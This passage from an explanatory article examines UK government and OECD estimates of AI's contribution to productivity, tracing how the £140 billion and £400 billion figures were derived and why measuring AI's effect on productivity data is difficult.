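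Adoption is an input to the calculation behind this table, so the UK's high position is not evidence that British firms were adopting AI quickly. In the invented example, halving the rise in adoption would halve every gain. Even the UK's starting rate was a prediction. The economists judged the British and Japanese surveys too different from the others, so they predicted both countries' adoption from their digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. Their estimate for the UK would therefore have been the same if British firms had used AI twice as much.

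Estimating adoption from a rise in productivity would require knowing the gain per task, even if AI were known to have caused the rise. The same rise would imply four times as much adoption with a gain of 14% as with a gain of 56%.

### From percentage points to £140 billion

The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), published in January, explains how officials turned the OECD's range into pounds. They assumed that AI adoption would grow by the same proportion every year, from 5% of firms in 2024 to 30%, 47% or 60% in 2034. Their middle case for 2030, six years into the decade, runs as follows:

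- Adoption in 2030 is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^0.6, or 19.2%.
- That is 40.8% of the way to the 2034 rate (19.2 ÷ 47).
- The OECD's growth rate of 0.97 points a year adds up to 10.1% over ten years, and 40.8% of that is 4.1%.
- 4.1% of a £2,840 billion economy is about £117 billion.

The slow and fast cases give about £55 billion and £140 billion.

The method seems to count some of the gain twice. It credits AI with about 1% of extra output in 2024, before any of the projected growth has happened, because it includes the 5% of firms that already used AI. Counting only the rise in adoption since 2024 would reduce the middle case to about £97 billion.

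The officials' adoption path is also hard to compare with survey data. It reaches about 8% in 2026 in the middle case and 7% in the slow one. Both rates are far below the 26% that BICS found that March, but above the roughly 3.5% of firms with ten or more employees that used AI extensively in June. Neither BICS measure matches the OECD's definition, so Britain could be well ahead of the path or behind it.

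The UK government dated the £140 billion gain to 2030, but Reeves dated it to 2035. The projected gain grows quickly after 2030. If the economy kept growing at the rate officials assumed, their method would give about £120 billion in 2034 in the slow case and £410 billion in the fast one. So £140 billion is the highest projection for 2030 but close to the lowest for 2035. Reeves probably attached the 2030 figure to the end of the OECD's ten-year period by mistake.

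The government's earlier figure, £400 billion by 2030, was nearly three times the top of the later range. It appeared in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned from Public First. Stan noted that Narayan did not withdraw the figure in an answer to Parliament about it on 26 October 2026.

The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps*, a document on AI skills last updated in November 2025, had already credited Google's report for the £400 billion figure. Weinstein (2025), a Google executive, wrote in *AI’s potential to tackle the UK’s productivity puzzle* that half of that amount depended on workers adopting AI. Adoption was therefore an assumption behind the figure, as it was in the OECD's estimate.

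Stan gives the government's new central estimate as £120 billion. This is probably January's £117 billion rounded up, in which case the government had not made a new forecast that autumn. Another £400 billion figure is BCG's estimate of the total that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add to UK output over a decade, whereas the government's estimate is for a single year.

### What executives, workers and industries show

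Executives in the four countries surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity much more over the next three years than it had so far. They predicted an average gain of 1.4% over that period, or just under 0.5% a year. American executives predicted 2.25%. Across all four countries, executives expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so nearly half of the average productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

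In a later estimate for the UK, the Bank of England calculated in November 2026 that AI had raised productivity at the firms it surveyed by about 0.5% over three years, according to the Economics Observatory's *Is the UK economy well placed to benefit from artificial intelligence?* That is consistent with most executives seeing no effect. If one firm in nine gained 4.5% and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.5%.

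Workers reported larger effects. Bick and colleagues asked people who used AI at work how much time it had saved them in the previous week, and counted everyone else as saving none. The average saving was 2.3% of working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, where national averages ranged from 1.0% to 1.8%. In a 40-hour week, that is about 55 minutes in the United States and 34 minutes in Europe.

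From these answers, the economists suggest that AI raised labour productivity in the US by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than in the European countries. That estimate is the gap in time saved, so it assumes that workers used all the time to produce more. Some may instead have checked their work more carefully or taken a longer break. Executives could easily fail to notice a saving of half an hour a week, especially if it made no difference to sales per employee, which is how Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity.

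Official statistics offer some evidence that AI adoption raises productivity. Bick and colleagues compared industries in 29 European countries and found that where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew by 2 to 5 points more in total over periods ending in 2024. They found no significant link for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that the same industries had always grown faster. In the US, a 10-point higher share of workers using AI was associated with 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend, or 3.7 points when measured from 2019.

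The economists say these links are not causal, and the size of the American one supports this. If 43% of workers use AI and it saves 2.3% of all hours, another 10 users per 100 workers would save only about 0.5% of hours. The productivity growth linked to that increase in users is five to seven times as large. AI may have benefits besides saving time, but industries such as software that were growing quickly for other reasons probably also adopted it sooner. The European results cannot show where the UK ranks either, because the Eurostat survey they rely on does not cover it.

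The adoption survey from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also asks firms about productivity, but a change in the answers between 2025 and 2026 would be hard to interpret. The share of firms using AI doubled between the two rounds, so about half of the users in 2026 were new. Suppose 60% of established users and 40% of new ones report higher productivity. The share of all users reporting higher productivity would fall from 60% to 50%, even though no firm was doing worse. The answers are also self-reported, and a firm that has just paid for AI has a reason to believe it works.

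### How small the signal would be

Suppose AI saves 2% of all working hours over two years, and half of that time goes into extra output. The gain in productivity growth is then:

2% × ½ ÷ 2 years = 0.5 percentage points a year

That would be a big improvement for an economy whose productivity was expected to grow by 1% a year, but it would still be hard to see in the data. Ordinary revisions to a year's GDP growth can be a few tenths of a percentage point, equal to most of the improvement. Exceptional revisions are much larger. In 2023 the ONS raised its estimate of growth in 2021, a year distorted by the pandemic, from 7.6% to 8.7%.

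Productivity also swings from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in July to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures cited by the Economics Observatory. That is 1.5 points above the rate the forecaster expected, or three times the gain in the example. The rise came a few months after the pledge, but the Bank of England's estimate implies that AI added only 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Economists at Morgan Stanley attributed the rise mainly to stronger output in high-value services, especially technology.

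Averaging growth over several years reduces the noise, but slowly. If growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point a year, and each year is independent of the last, it would take 16 years to distinguish a 0.5-point gain in annual growth from chance.

Testing the pledge requires a comparison with other countries, which would take far longer. The US lead over Europe in time saved was 0.9% of working hours. Under the same assumptions as in the example, that lead would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, and confirming a gap of that size between two countries would take more than 150 years. In practice, a strong year often follows a weak one, which would shorten the wait, but not enough to make the test useful for judging a government.

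### Delays and missing output

The gains may also arrive years after adoption, as they did when American factories switched to electric power. While a firm adapts, the hours staff spend on training and reorganisation count as hours worked but produce nothing the firm can sell that year. Productivity can therefore fall at first, and the country adopting AI most seriously could briefly look worse than one that had barely started. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* suggests that many British firms were at this stage in 2026.

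GDP also leaves out some of the benefits, because it mostly counts what people pay for. If someone uses a free chatbot to draft a letter instead of paying an adviser £200, they get their letter and keep the money, but the adviser's £200 of output disappears from GDP. Productivity statistics do capture the benefit of a firm using a free chatbot if the firm produces more or needs fewer hours. When a firm pays an American company for AI, the fee counts as an import, so some of the value of British adoption appears in American output.

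Public services are a further problem, since most have no market price. For some, such as health and education, the ONS counts activities like operations performed or pupils taught, with some adjustments for quality. For others, such as defence, it assumes output equals the cost of providing the service. If AI lets a defence office do the same work with fewer people, measured output falls along with the cost, so measured productivity barely changes. Other G7 countries divide services between the two methods differently, which makes their figures harder to compare with Britain's.

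### The case for productivity as a test

Despite these problems, productivity is closer to what ministers wanted than any count of users. A firm reporting in BICS that it uses AI does not in itself make anyone better off. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls productivity growth the most important determinant of higher living standards in the long run.

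A productivity measure is also much harder to satisfy with shallow use. A government could raise the adoption rate by giving every small firm a free chatbot licence, but output per hour would rise only if the chatbots helped firms produce more or work fewer hours. BCG estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf tools would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth, compared with about 0.8 points if the most exposed industries also built specialised tools into their work. According to BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, the consultancy multiplied the same three kinds of number as the OECD, so its figures are also projections that take adoption as given.

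Productivity data are therefore better for judging whether AI adoption has raised productivity than which country adopted fastest. The UK could lead the G7 in productivity growth because its banks had a good year, or it could adopt AI fastest and see the benefit only in the 2030s. Its mix of industries also means it would probably gain more than Germany or Italy from the same adoption rate. Services produce about 80% of British output, and much of that is the finance, legal and consulting work that AI can most easily speed up.
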